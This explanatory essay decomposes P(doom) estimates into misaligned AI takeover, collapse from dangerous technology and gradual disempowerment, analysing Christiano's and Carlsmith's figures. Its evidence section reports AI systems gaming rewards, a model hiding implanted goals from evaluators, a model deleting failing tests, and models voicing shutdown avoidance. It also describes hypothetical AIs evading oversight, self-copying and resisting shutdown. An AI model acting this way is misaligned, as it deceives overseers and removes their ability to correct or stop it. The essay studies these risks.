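# Splitting P(doom) into misaligned AI, societal collapse from dangerous technology, and gradual disempowerment

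## What P(doom) measures and how it can be split

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to human extinction or another permanent catastrophe for humanity. The term began as an inside joke among internet rationalists in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong*, and became widely known in 2023. Public estimates range from 0% (venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.99% (AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, as listed in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

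P(doom) estimates are subjective probabilities. They measure how strongly someone believes an outcome will happen, unlike casino odds, which measure how often an outcome occurs over many trials. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). Each person chooses a number by weighing how soon powerful systems will arrive, how hard they will be to control and how well governments will cope.

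The vaguest part of P(doom) is the word "doom". Existential catastrophe is a more careful term, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three end states within it. In extinction, no living humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may be numerous and comfortable. Because all three states are permanent, a disaster that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could recover.

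### Why two people with the same number may disagree

A P(doom) estimate depends on which event counts as doom. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says at the outset that he means only extinction, but many people include other outcomes. Somebody who expects AI to seize control and keep a few thousand humans alive out of scientific interest could truthfully answer "about zero" to Gowers's question and "about 100%" to a question that included disempowerment. Journalists also blur this distinction. Axios describes the 10% to 25% given by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as his estimate of a catastrophic outcome, while Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, gives the same range as an example of the odds that a runaway AI exterminates humankind.

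Then there is the deadline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and that he put this at ">10% within the next decade". By the standards of the genre this is a clear statement, since it has both an event and a date. Yet Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which is a much stronger claim. The annual hazard helps to show how much stronger. This is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A 10% chance over ten years corresponds to a steady hazard of about 1.05% a year. At that rate the chance by the end of 2030 is only about 4%, and the chance by 2100 is about 54%. So 4%, 10% and 54% can all express one and the same belief. (Real hazards need not be steady, and many people expect the danger to bunch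 around the arrival of some particular capability.)

The third source of confusion is whether an estimate already accounts for preventive effort. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces Hubinger's post in full but introduces it with a condition that Hubinger did not write, "without proper safeguards". Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI that is far more capable than people pursue the goals its makers intend. It is unclear whether his 10% already accounts for the chance that somebody finds such a plan.

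A P(doom) figure may be a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, a person might see a 40% chance of doom if companies race ahead and a 5% chance if governments slow them down, and consider the two futures equally likely. Her overall figure is then 22.5%, and she could defensibly quote any of the three. Worse, a person who thinks racing ahead would be deadly, and therefore trusts humanity to stop, may report the same low number as a person who thinks AI is harmless.

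A survey at Harvard University shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a question's wording afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience's answers with those of AI researchers in 2023, who gave a median of 5% for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Before the event, the audience's median was between 40% and 60%. The Harvard question had an extra parenthesis about AI development going on "unimpeded", but the audience had also chosen to attend and the surveys were more than two years apart, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the added condition.

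### Three pathways

Stating the event, the date and the conditions would clear up much of this, but it would not explain how the catastrophe comes about. Authors classify the possible causes in different ways. Axios reports two broad paths, in which humans either weaponise AI or lose control of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, into five classes according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. The three pathways below are a working classification that doesn't come from any single author.

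Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A capable system might seek resources and freedom from interruption without any malice, because they help with almost any goal. The feared result is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In a scenario built from the elements that Axios lists, a company lets its AI help design a more powerful successor, faster than any engineer can follow. The successor's goals differ from the intended ones. It evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown, and cripples the infrastructure people would need to respond.

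On the second pathway, the AI may do exactly what its users ask. The danger is that technology empowers individuals and small groups to do what once required a large organisation or a state. The worst case involves self-replicating technology, meaning anything people make or alter that copies itself, because the harm can grow far beyond the initial release. Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which a robotics company is caught up in an armed conflict between its industry and the world's governments. The company's robots use public information to build and run a secret laboratory. Drones then release lethal pathogens everywhere, while the company keeps a vaccine to protect its own staff and to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most humans die within months. A less lethal release might cause temporary or permanent societal collapse, the breakdown of the institutions and supply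 systems on which large populations depend.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any planned seizure of power by AI. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of how this could happen, robots take over nearly all work and become the main producers and consumers. AI advisers control politicians, and later AI systems hold office themselves. In region after region, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. People protest, but they no longer have the money or the votes to stop this, and most of them starve. Each step benefits whoever takes it, and a landowner who kept growing food would earn less than the neighbours. This is a coordination failure, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had kept to an agreement.

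### Adding the parts

Pathways are disjoint when no outcome counts under two of them, and the probabilities of disjoint pathways add. When pathways overlap, simple addition counts some worlds twice, and the correct rule subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to AI takeover and 15% to a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, and both figures include the same 5% chance that a misaligned AI takes over by releasing pathogens. The probability of at least one of these outcomes is 30%, not 35%, because adding the two figures counts that 5% twice.

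Making overlapping pathways disjoint requires a rule for assigning each scenario to one cause. Critch and Tsimerman put their classes in a fixed order (unintentional, then killing by states, institutions, individuals and finally AI itself) and assign each scenario to the first class that fits. This prevents double counting, but it also affects the sizes of the classes, since AI comes last and gets only the scenarios that fit no earlier class. If a terrorist group and its AI system both want everyone dead, the scenario counts as killing by individuals. The rule doesn't settle every case. In the story of the machine economy, machines kill violent protesters "as pests", yet Critch and Tsimerman class the whole story as unintentional. A reader who blames the machines' goals would move it to misaligned AI.

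Only permanent collapse counts toward P(doom), so an estimate for collapse must also account for the chance of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that the world then reaches an existential end state. If there is a 40% chance of collapse and a 25% chance that the survivors never recover, collapse contributes 10 percentage points to P(doom). Their method also adds a separate term for existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe. Omitting this term, which usually covers gradual disempowerment, sets the probability of those outcomes to zero.

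Another way to split P(doom) is to assign each doomed world to whichever catastrophe comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AI takes over in 20% of worlds, 10% of the remaining worlds collapse for good, and humans gradually lose control in 25% of those still left. Collapse then accounts for 10% of the remaining 80%, or 8 percentage points, and gradual loss of control for 25% of the remaining 72%, or 18 points. The total is 46%, less than the 55% sum of the three figures, because the second and third apply only to the worlds that remain. Subtracting the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes from 1 gives the same total: 1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75) = 0.46.

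If the takeover problem were completely solved, the total would fall to 1 − (0.90 × 0.75), or 32.5%. The drop is 13.5 points rather than 20 because the worlds saved from takeover would still face the other two dangers, and 6.5 points' worth of them would fail.

| Pathway | Takeover comes first | Takeover prevented | Gradual loss comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 20 | 0 | 15 |
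| Permanent collapse | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 18 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Total (%) | 46 | 32.5 | 46 |

The last column uses the same three percentages but assumes that gradual loss of control comes first, then takeover, then collapse. The total stays the same, but the shares change, and gradual disempowerment moves from second place to first. Anyone who calls one pathway "the largest" is therefore assuming an order, usually without saying so. The middle column also assumes that preventing takeover leaves the other two percentages unchanged. A well-aligned AI might lower them, or might speed up the handover of decisions to machines.

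### Is the number worth having?

Many people think P(doom) figures are made up. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recommends tying vague predictions to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He suspects that people often share these numbers to get attention or make small talk.

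Harford is slightly more receptive to forecasts of smaller losses, which people can check. In a project involving Tetlock, AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These forecasts specify an event and a date, but they miss a good part of what people mean by doom, because a count of deaths would not capture a future in which humans are comfortable but permanently powerless.

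An essay from the Cosmos Institute takes the objection further. Estimating the chance of a one-off event requires deciding what kind of event it is, and AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe for a species. Each description suggests a different probability, and there is no principle for choosing between them. No outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30% was wrong either, because that estimate allows for both survival and disaster. The essay favours testing narrower claims, such as whether a particular way of training produces deceptive behaviour.

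Some people who fear AI a great deal also dislike the number. They consider it a dumb meme that makes vague talk seem precise and treats the future as something to forecast, like the weather, when it depends on what people decide to do. The host of Doom Debates, an interview programme that regularly asks guests for their P(doom), partly agrees. He says that if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, debating 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests reject that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. In the host's view, that gap explained most of their disagreement over policy. He thinks P(doom) is the first thing to ask about, even if the answer may provide only one bit of information.

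This seems right as a defence of rough sorting, but it doesn't help distinguish between two people who both answer 46%. One might put 40 points on takeover and 3 on each of the other two pathways, while the other puts 40 on gradual disempowerment and 3 on each of the rest. The first has good reason to fund alignment research. The second might feel barely safer even if that research succeeded completely, and would care more about who owns the machines and whether voters can still overrule them. Harford tells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether that power would sit in mainframes or laptops. He uses it to argue against P(doom), but it works at least as well as an argument for splitting P(doom) by pathway.

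Splitting P(doom) also partly meets the Cosmos Institute's demand, because each part has its own evidence. Tests for deceptive behaviour, for example, are relevant to takeover but barely relevant to whether a small group could make a pathogen. The parts are still guesses, though, and may be harder to estimate than the whole. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) broke the number into four component probabilities, but they knew of no expert estimates for any of them and used their own rough guesses. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is one of the few people to have published a breakdown of his own beliefs, and the categories he used in 2023 partly overlap.

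## Paul Christiano's 2023 breakdown

Christiano published his breakdown in April 2023, after he quoted a few numbers on a podcast and saw people misinterpret them. He had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. People had been asking him several different questions as if they were one, so he answered each separately. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, a post that collects readers' diagrams of the estimates, also lists them in full:

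| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% additional extinction; 15% other failures |

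"Powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and the ten years start from that point. "Most humans" means more than half. Takeover means that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. Christiano thought this would be pretty bad on average because humanity would have given up control over its destiny, though he allowed that the resulting future might not be objectively terrible.

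The three totals overlap. The 11% of worlds in which takeover kills most people count toward both the 22% and the 20%, so the chance of takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. The other failures add 15 points, for a total of 46%.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI arriving at 11%, and the chance of a takeover that most people survive for at least that long at another 11%. He gives 9% to mass death without a takeover, 15% to the future going permanently wrong in some other way, and 54% to none of these. Most people are still alive after ten years in 26 of the 46 percentage points that make up his P(doom), so counting only mass death would leave out more than half of it.

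Christiano gives 9% first as the probability that most humans die and then as the probability of extinction. When a reader asked what "dying" meant, he replied that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two were about equally likely. If the world could recover from a third of these disasters, they would contribute 6 points instead of 9, and the total would fall to 43%.

### Matching the figures to the three pathways

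The obvious way to map Christiano's estimates onto the three categories is to assign 22 percentage points to misaligned AI, 9 to societal collapse from dangerous technology and 15 to gradual disempowerment. This is a reasonable first approximation, but all three matches are loose.

Christiano defines takeover by who governs at the end, however they came to power. The definition covers a society that gradually hands control to AI systems that care little about it, as well as one that loses a sudden struggle. Christiano described a slow loss of control in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", so his 22% may already include some of what others call gradual disempowerment.

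The 9% covers "more destructive war or terrorism". Terrorism fits the second pathway well, but a war between great powers fits less well. Christiano gave no separate figure for either, or for self-replicating weapons. The 9% also includes only outcomes in which most people die, so a permanent collapse of society that more than half the population survived would have to go into the 15%.

Of the three figures, the 15% matches its category, gradual disempowerment, least closely. Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Slow loss of control would belong here but isn't among the examples. Some of these outcomes could also happen quickly. A dictator could use perfectly obedient AI to make his rule permanent, and governments could make an unwise commitment within a day. The 15% is best read as "everything else", and the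 published figures don't show how much of it is gradual disempowerment.

Then there is the 7% for later takeover. In these worlds the AI systems that people build don't take over. They go on to build smarter systems, and at some point those do, after human intellectual work has become basically obsolete. Someone who asks what the machines wanted would call this misaligned AI. Someone who asks what people did wrong might say that they let machines run AI development until nobody could take it back, and would count it as gradual disempowerment. Moving the 7 points changes the split:

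| Pathway | Later takeover counted as misaligned AI | Later takeover counted as gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 22 | 15 |
| Collapse from dangerous technology | 9 | 9 |
| Gradual disempowerment and other failures | 15 | 22 |
| Total (%) | 46 | 46 |

Moving the 7 points makes a different pathway the largest, although Christiano's beliefs haven't changed. Moving 3.5 of them produces a tie at 18.5, and moving any more reverses the order.

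The 7 points probably belong with misaligned AI. "Later" need not mean "slow": Christiano told a reader that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI. The remedy is also largely the same, since somebody has to make sure that AI systems build successors which still care about people. But this is a judgement about which similarities matter, and a person who mainly studies institutions could reasonably make the other choice. (How many deaths would move along with the 7 points is anyone's guess. Christiano didn't say how the 11% of fatal takeovers divides between the earlier and later kinds, and the readers who drew diagrams had to make up that part.)

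The choice also affects how much good a solution to "the takeover problem" appears to do. Of the 78 futures in 100 without a takeover, 24 (31%) go wrong anyway. If preventing all takeover made the other 22 fare like those 78, the total would fall to about 31% rather than 24%, because some of the 22 would still fail in other ways. On the same assumption, a solution that worked only on the systems humans build would leave a total of 36%, since 31 of the remaining 85 futures are bad.

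### How firm the numbers are

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which taken literally means steps of about a factor of three, such as 10%, 30% and 100%. He also said his answers changed from day to day, usually without new evidence, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The gap between 22 and 15 is small compared with those swings, so the figures would be poor evidence about which pathway is largest even without the reclassification problem.

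Christiano's estimates also differ in how much thought he gave them. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job. On everything else he described himself as "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". He didn't recommend deferring to the 15%, and definitely not to the rest. About two thirds of the 46% therefore comes from casual guesses, including all of the second and third pathways and the 7 points that can be moved between pathways.

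All the estimates allow for people trying to prevent disaster. When a reader asked what would happen if nobody made any policy effort, Christiano first suggested a 50% chance of takeover, compared with his usual estimate of 22%. He then clarified that the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build, for which his usual estimate was 15%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90%, provided that nothing else went wrong first.

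On these figures, expected effort lowers the risk from human-built systems by 35 percentage points, more than any pathway contributes to the 46%. The 15% estimate already assumes this effort, so it can't justify making less of it. However, Christiano doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent world, since voluntary measures are hard to separate from regulation, and companies might fix the problem because they want a good product.

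The reader who prompted this exchange put the chance of doom above 95% if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano was answering a slightly different question. He was imagining a world where nobody tries to address the danger, while the reader clarified in a later comment that they meant one where people try but their measures are insufficient. The reader's condition already assumes much of the failure, which makes a figure near 100% less surprising. Christiano still thought some real disagreement remained. He had "very little idea about how real a problem takeover will be", and said that somebody confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures, which would put takeover alone at about 44%.

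Another reader asked what would happen to the estimates if every alignment researcher quit. Christiano answered that his predictions weren't very related to any alignment research then under way. His uncertainty was about how hard the problem would turn out to be. He didn't know whether models would learn to behave well in training while pursuing other goals (deceptive alignment), whether a model that learned to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, or how much useful intellectual work AI systems would do before they became able to take over.

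### Replies from readers

One person who replied to Christiano gave different estimates. They put the chance of AI taking over before alignment is solved at 40%, and the chance of misuse, such as AI-designed weapons, causing an existential catastrophe at 10%. They also set aside 33% for "Knightian uncertainty", an economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can put odds on, because events might not fit any of the categories. The results were 36% for things going fine, 33% for the unknown and 31% for doom, including 24% for takeover.

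The writer left out the working, but the figures come out right if misuse has the first chance to strike:

Misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%

Takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%

These add up to 31%. Without the unknown third, the same assumptions give 46%. That happens to match Christiano's total, but it consists of 36 points for takeover and 10 for misuse, with no third pathway. The writer noticed that many of the numbers resembled Christiano's and guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are, and the matching total is a good example.

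The writer left out the third pathway, arguing that the world is "really robust" and would take active effort to derail. Christiano partly agreed. He thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, where no "outer feedback loop" corrects mistakes. Survivors of a plague or a war have strong reasons to change course, but a society that has made a foolish permanent commitment, or gone collectively mad, may have nobody outside it to notice and push back. The writer accepted this summary, which makes the absence of a third pathway harder to defend. The two already had similar estimates for war, terrorism and weapons, at 9% and 7%.

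A third participant, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80 to 90%, was surprised by the 46% because they had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%. Anyone who had heard only his 22% takeover estimate could have made the same mistake. The participant also asked what to call the 46%, given that Christiano didn't consider most of it to be "from AI". Christiano had written that AI might speed up change so much that something else killed everyone shortly afterwards. He wouldn't describe those deaths as coming from AI, though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. If the 9% and the 15% both count as "something else", 24 of his 46 points fall outside a strict reading of "doom from AI", so his P(doom) is 22% or 46% depending on how a questioner phrases the causal link.

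Others disagreed about whether the 15% deserved attention now. One reader thought it might be a great opportunity because few people were working on ways that humanity could lose its mind, and Christiano seemed to rate that danger about as highly as takeover. This slightly overstates his estimate, as the 15% also covers other failures. Another reader replied that the danger would probably be much harder to influence than takeover, since it would come later, when the world already had a huge supply of superhuman AI labour and today's work might count for little. That is a fair objection to working on it early, but it doesn't make the danger smaller.

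A later commenter used the breakdown to compare how much of different people's P(doom) comes from extinction. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which is at least three quarters of his total. The death of most humans accounts for 20 of Christiano's 46 percentage points, or 43%, and extinction presumably accounts for less. The comparison is rough because the deadlines differ, but it suggests that Christiano's higher P(doom), unlike Buterin's, consists mainly of outcomes in which people live on without control of their future.

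### What Christiano has said since

Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the annual hazard rises from 4% in the first year to an average of about 5.9% in the second and third. The 15% matches his 2023 figure for takeover by human-built systems only by coincidence, since the earlier estimate had no deadline.

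His main reason for concern was that AI might soon automate AI research. Each advance would then supply more and better automated researchers, and within six months of full automation the field might make more algorithmic progress than it had since the Transformer, the nearly ten-year-old design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. This scenario falls between the 15% and the 7% from 2023. AI systems would be designing the dangerous systems, as in the later kind of takeover, but the whole process could take only months. That speed is another reason not to count the 7% as gradual disempowerment.

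By November he sounded more worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presented this as a firmer estimate than Christiano gave. In ratio terms, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so the remark is compatible with what he wrote in September. He may still have raised his estimate, since Constantin also reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results produced by OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

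A week before the interview appeared, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). That is over three times his September figure for the same period, but the September figure allowed for people slowing down. In 2023 he had likewise given 15% with preventive effort and 50% without it. He told the audience that he hoped governments would sharply slow development, but that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

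All of these later figures are for takeover or loss of control. Christiano hasn't given new numbers for war and terrorism, or for permanent dystopia without a takeover, so his April 2023 guesses are still his only ones for the second and third pathways.

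## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of misaligned AI takeover

Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22% but didn't publish his reasoning. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained his own estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke one version of the worry about AI takeover into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. The result was about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers should live to see it.

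The 5% covers only AI systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. It leaves out people who misuse obedient AI, and misaligned systems that do harm without trying to gain power. Carlsmith thinks harm of that last kind is easier to contain, because a capable system seeking power would resist efforts to stop it. Fallout from a nuclear meltdown, by comparison, is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the clean-up crew.

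### The six premises

Carlsmith first estimates the probability that building the dangerous kind of system will become possible and affordable. Such a system has three properties. It outperforms the best people at something that brings real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It makes plans, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. And that model is good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or if someone tried to switch it off. Carlsmith put the probability at 65% and told readers with different forecasts to use their own.

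Carlsmith next gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. Running a company or a research programme takes planning and a grasp of the wider situation, so people will pay for machines that have both. He also counts it as an incentive if these abilities are a by-product of the way the machines are built. For example, if people want tables and the cheapest ones happen to be flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. He leaves 20% for the possibility that simpler tools might do the same work, because he thinks people have often been wrong to assume that a machine needs some human ability to do a human task.

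Carlsmith assigned 40% to the alignment premise, that it will be much harder to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets than to build one that would, but still looks attractive enough to deploy. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system safe in every physically possible situation. He was much less sure that this would be so difficult for the situations that really arise, because developers can also limit what a system can do and where they use it.

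If all this holds, he put 65% on deployed systems seeking power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller accidents might prompt a fix first, and companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. But some developers are less careful than others and put pressure on the rest, and he was pessimistic about international agreement.

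He gave a 40% chance that the damage would grow until practically everyone permanently lost power, since a trillion-dollar disaster falls far short of that. Finally, he gave a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, though he said he hadn't thought much about this number. The other 5% is the chance that the machines would create a future worth having.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
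|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he didn't explain why in the notes announcing the increase. Someone who became certain of the feasibility and incentive premises but was no more pessimistic about alignment, and changed nothing else, would get 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. That calculation seems more apt in late 2026 than it did in 2022, given the mathematical results Christiano pointed to.

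All of these totals are unstable. When Carlsmith used his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### How training could produce unintended goals

The alignment premise depends on how developers make these systems. Developers repeatedly adjust a modern AI system to score better on some measure, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. This process can go wrong in two ways.

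The measure may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat race. The program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing. Another program, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, moved its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it had done so. Developers can fix such cases once they notice them. Carlsmith worries more about systems whose work people can no longer follow, since those systems could earn high ratings by hiding what they did or manipulating their raters.

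Even a perfect measure would leave the other problem. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a program to find its way out of mazes, and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit. The program might learn to look for exits or it might learn to look for green arrows, and nobody could tell which from its performance until it met a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Evolution did something similar to humans. It selected for passing on genes, and it produced creatures who like sex and status and who use birth control. (In an evolutionary simulation by Ackley and Littman, trees hid the agents from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.)

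A very capable system would probably understand its developers' intentions quite well, but alignment also requires it to care about them. A system that cared about something else and knew it was in training would still have a reason to behave well, because good behaviour would get it deployed and deployment would give it influence. Carlsmith doesn't treat such deception as inevitable. The best performers in training might be the systems that actually value what the developers reward, and researchers may learn to read a system's goals from its internal workings.

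### Why many goals make power useful

According to the instrumental convergence hypothesis, resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. This would give a system with the wrong goal a reason to try to take over, though it would not necessarily do so.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a simple example. Two teams of AI agents played in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned any for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. Controlling the objects helped both teams, so both learned to compete for them. However, this was a toy environment, and its designers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

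Carlsmith offers a counterexample to his own hypothesis. An AI system that runs an electricity grid might have a flaw in its objectives that makes it supply only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm without the system needing to hack into other computers or stop engineers from removing it. Training might discourage such plans so strongly that the system never considers them. He finds this possible but delicate, because the system would have to keep overlooking a strategy it can see and that would serve its objective.

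Most humans don't devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith's explanation is that gaining it usually takes too much effort or sacrifice. Few people will try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, good behaviour from an AI system that has little chance of seizing power is weak evidence of how a system that could seize it easily would behave.

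Systems with short-term objectives would have less use for power, since many plans for gaining it take time to work. But people want AI that can run factories and companies for years, which gives developers a reason to build systems with longer-term objectives.

### What experiments have found

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examined how well the evidence supported the steps from training to power-seeking. Hadshar also interviewed six AI researchers who already worked on existential risk. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, both in games and elsewhere. For example, a health-care screening program deployed in 2019 used the predicted cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Because less money goes to the care of Black patients, the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic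 conditions.

She found only a few examples of goals that matched the intended ones in training but diverged from them later, and those examples were open to interpretation. As of 2023, she found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. But two experiments from 2022 suggested a trend. In one, larger language models and models with more training on human ratings were more likely to flatter users and to express a desire for power or for avoiding shutdown. In the other, researchers gave agents a faulty goal, and the more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers intended, sometimes quite suddenly. The first result is much weaker than it sounds, because expressing a desire for power is not the same as trying to get it.

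Evidence of deception came later. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 introduction to extinction risk, describes an Anthropic experiment from January 2024 in which researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, though poorly, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported similar findings for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The Anthropic experiment shows that a model can hide a goal from its testers, but since the researchers had put the goal there, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden goals.

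By August 2025, a more mundane example resembling the boat race had appeared in a commercial product. A commenter on *The Problem* at the forum LessWrong complained that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was deleting failed software tests instead of fixing the code.

These results mostly concern the alignment premise. They make it more plausible that training produces unintended behaviour and that developers may miss some of it. They provide almost no evidence about Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, because nobody can test a takeover by experiment. A system that would seize power given the chance also has a strong reason to behave well until then. MIRI compares testing an AI system without real power to judging a future ruler by how they play a board game while they know you are watching.

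The LessWrong commenters argued about how far this objection goes. One imagined a city raising a dragon. However much its keepers learn while the dragon is small, they must eventually rely on those lessons when it can burn down the city, and they get only one try. A critic agreed that some risk always remains but said this doesn't show that the lessons will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, the critic argued, so it matters how the dangerous setting differs from the safe one. The critic conceded that the most worrying difference arises if the system is working against its keepers, because whether they notice a problem then depends on whether noticing would stop the takeover. The disagreement is partly about how many problems will show up early, and experiments on current models can help with that, but they can't settle what a system will do with its first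 real opportunity.

### Could other AI systems keep a rogue one in check?

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) objected to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review for Open Philanthropy. He argued that the world already contains powerful agents with objectionable aims, such as China and Amazon, and that competition keeps them in check. A rogue AI system would emerge among many other AI systems, and governments could intercept chip shipments or fire missiles at data centres. He thought humans would lose only if many different AI systems, including those working for rival armies, went wrong in the same way and together deceived everyone.

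Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems needn't protect people. Humans compete with one another, yet chimpanzees are still at their mercy. He imagined a world dominated by several AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, where no system can defeat the others but humans can't compete with any of them.

The systems also wouldn't need to conspire, because if nobody has worked out how to align advanced AI, everybody who builds it will build a misaligned version. Carlsmith seems right about this, and it removes much of the coincidence that Aschenbrenner found implausible. People might still win by keeping control of the chips, defending their networks with simpler AI tools, or getting useful work out of systems they don't fully trust. Carlsmith accepted that such advantages could help but expected most of them to be temporary.

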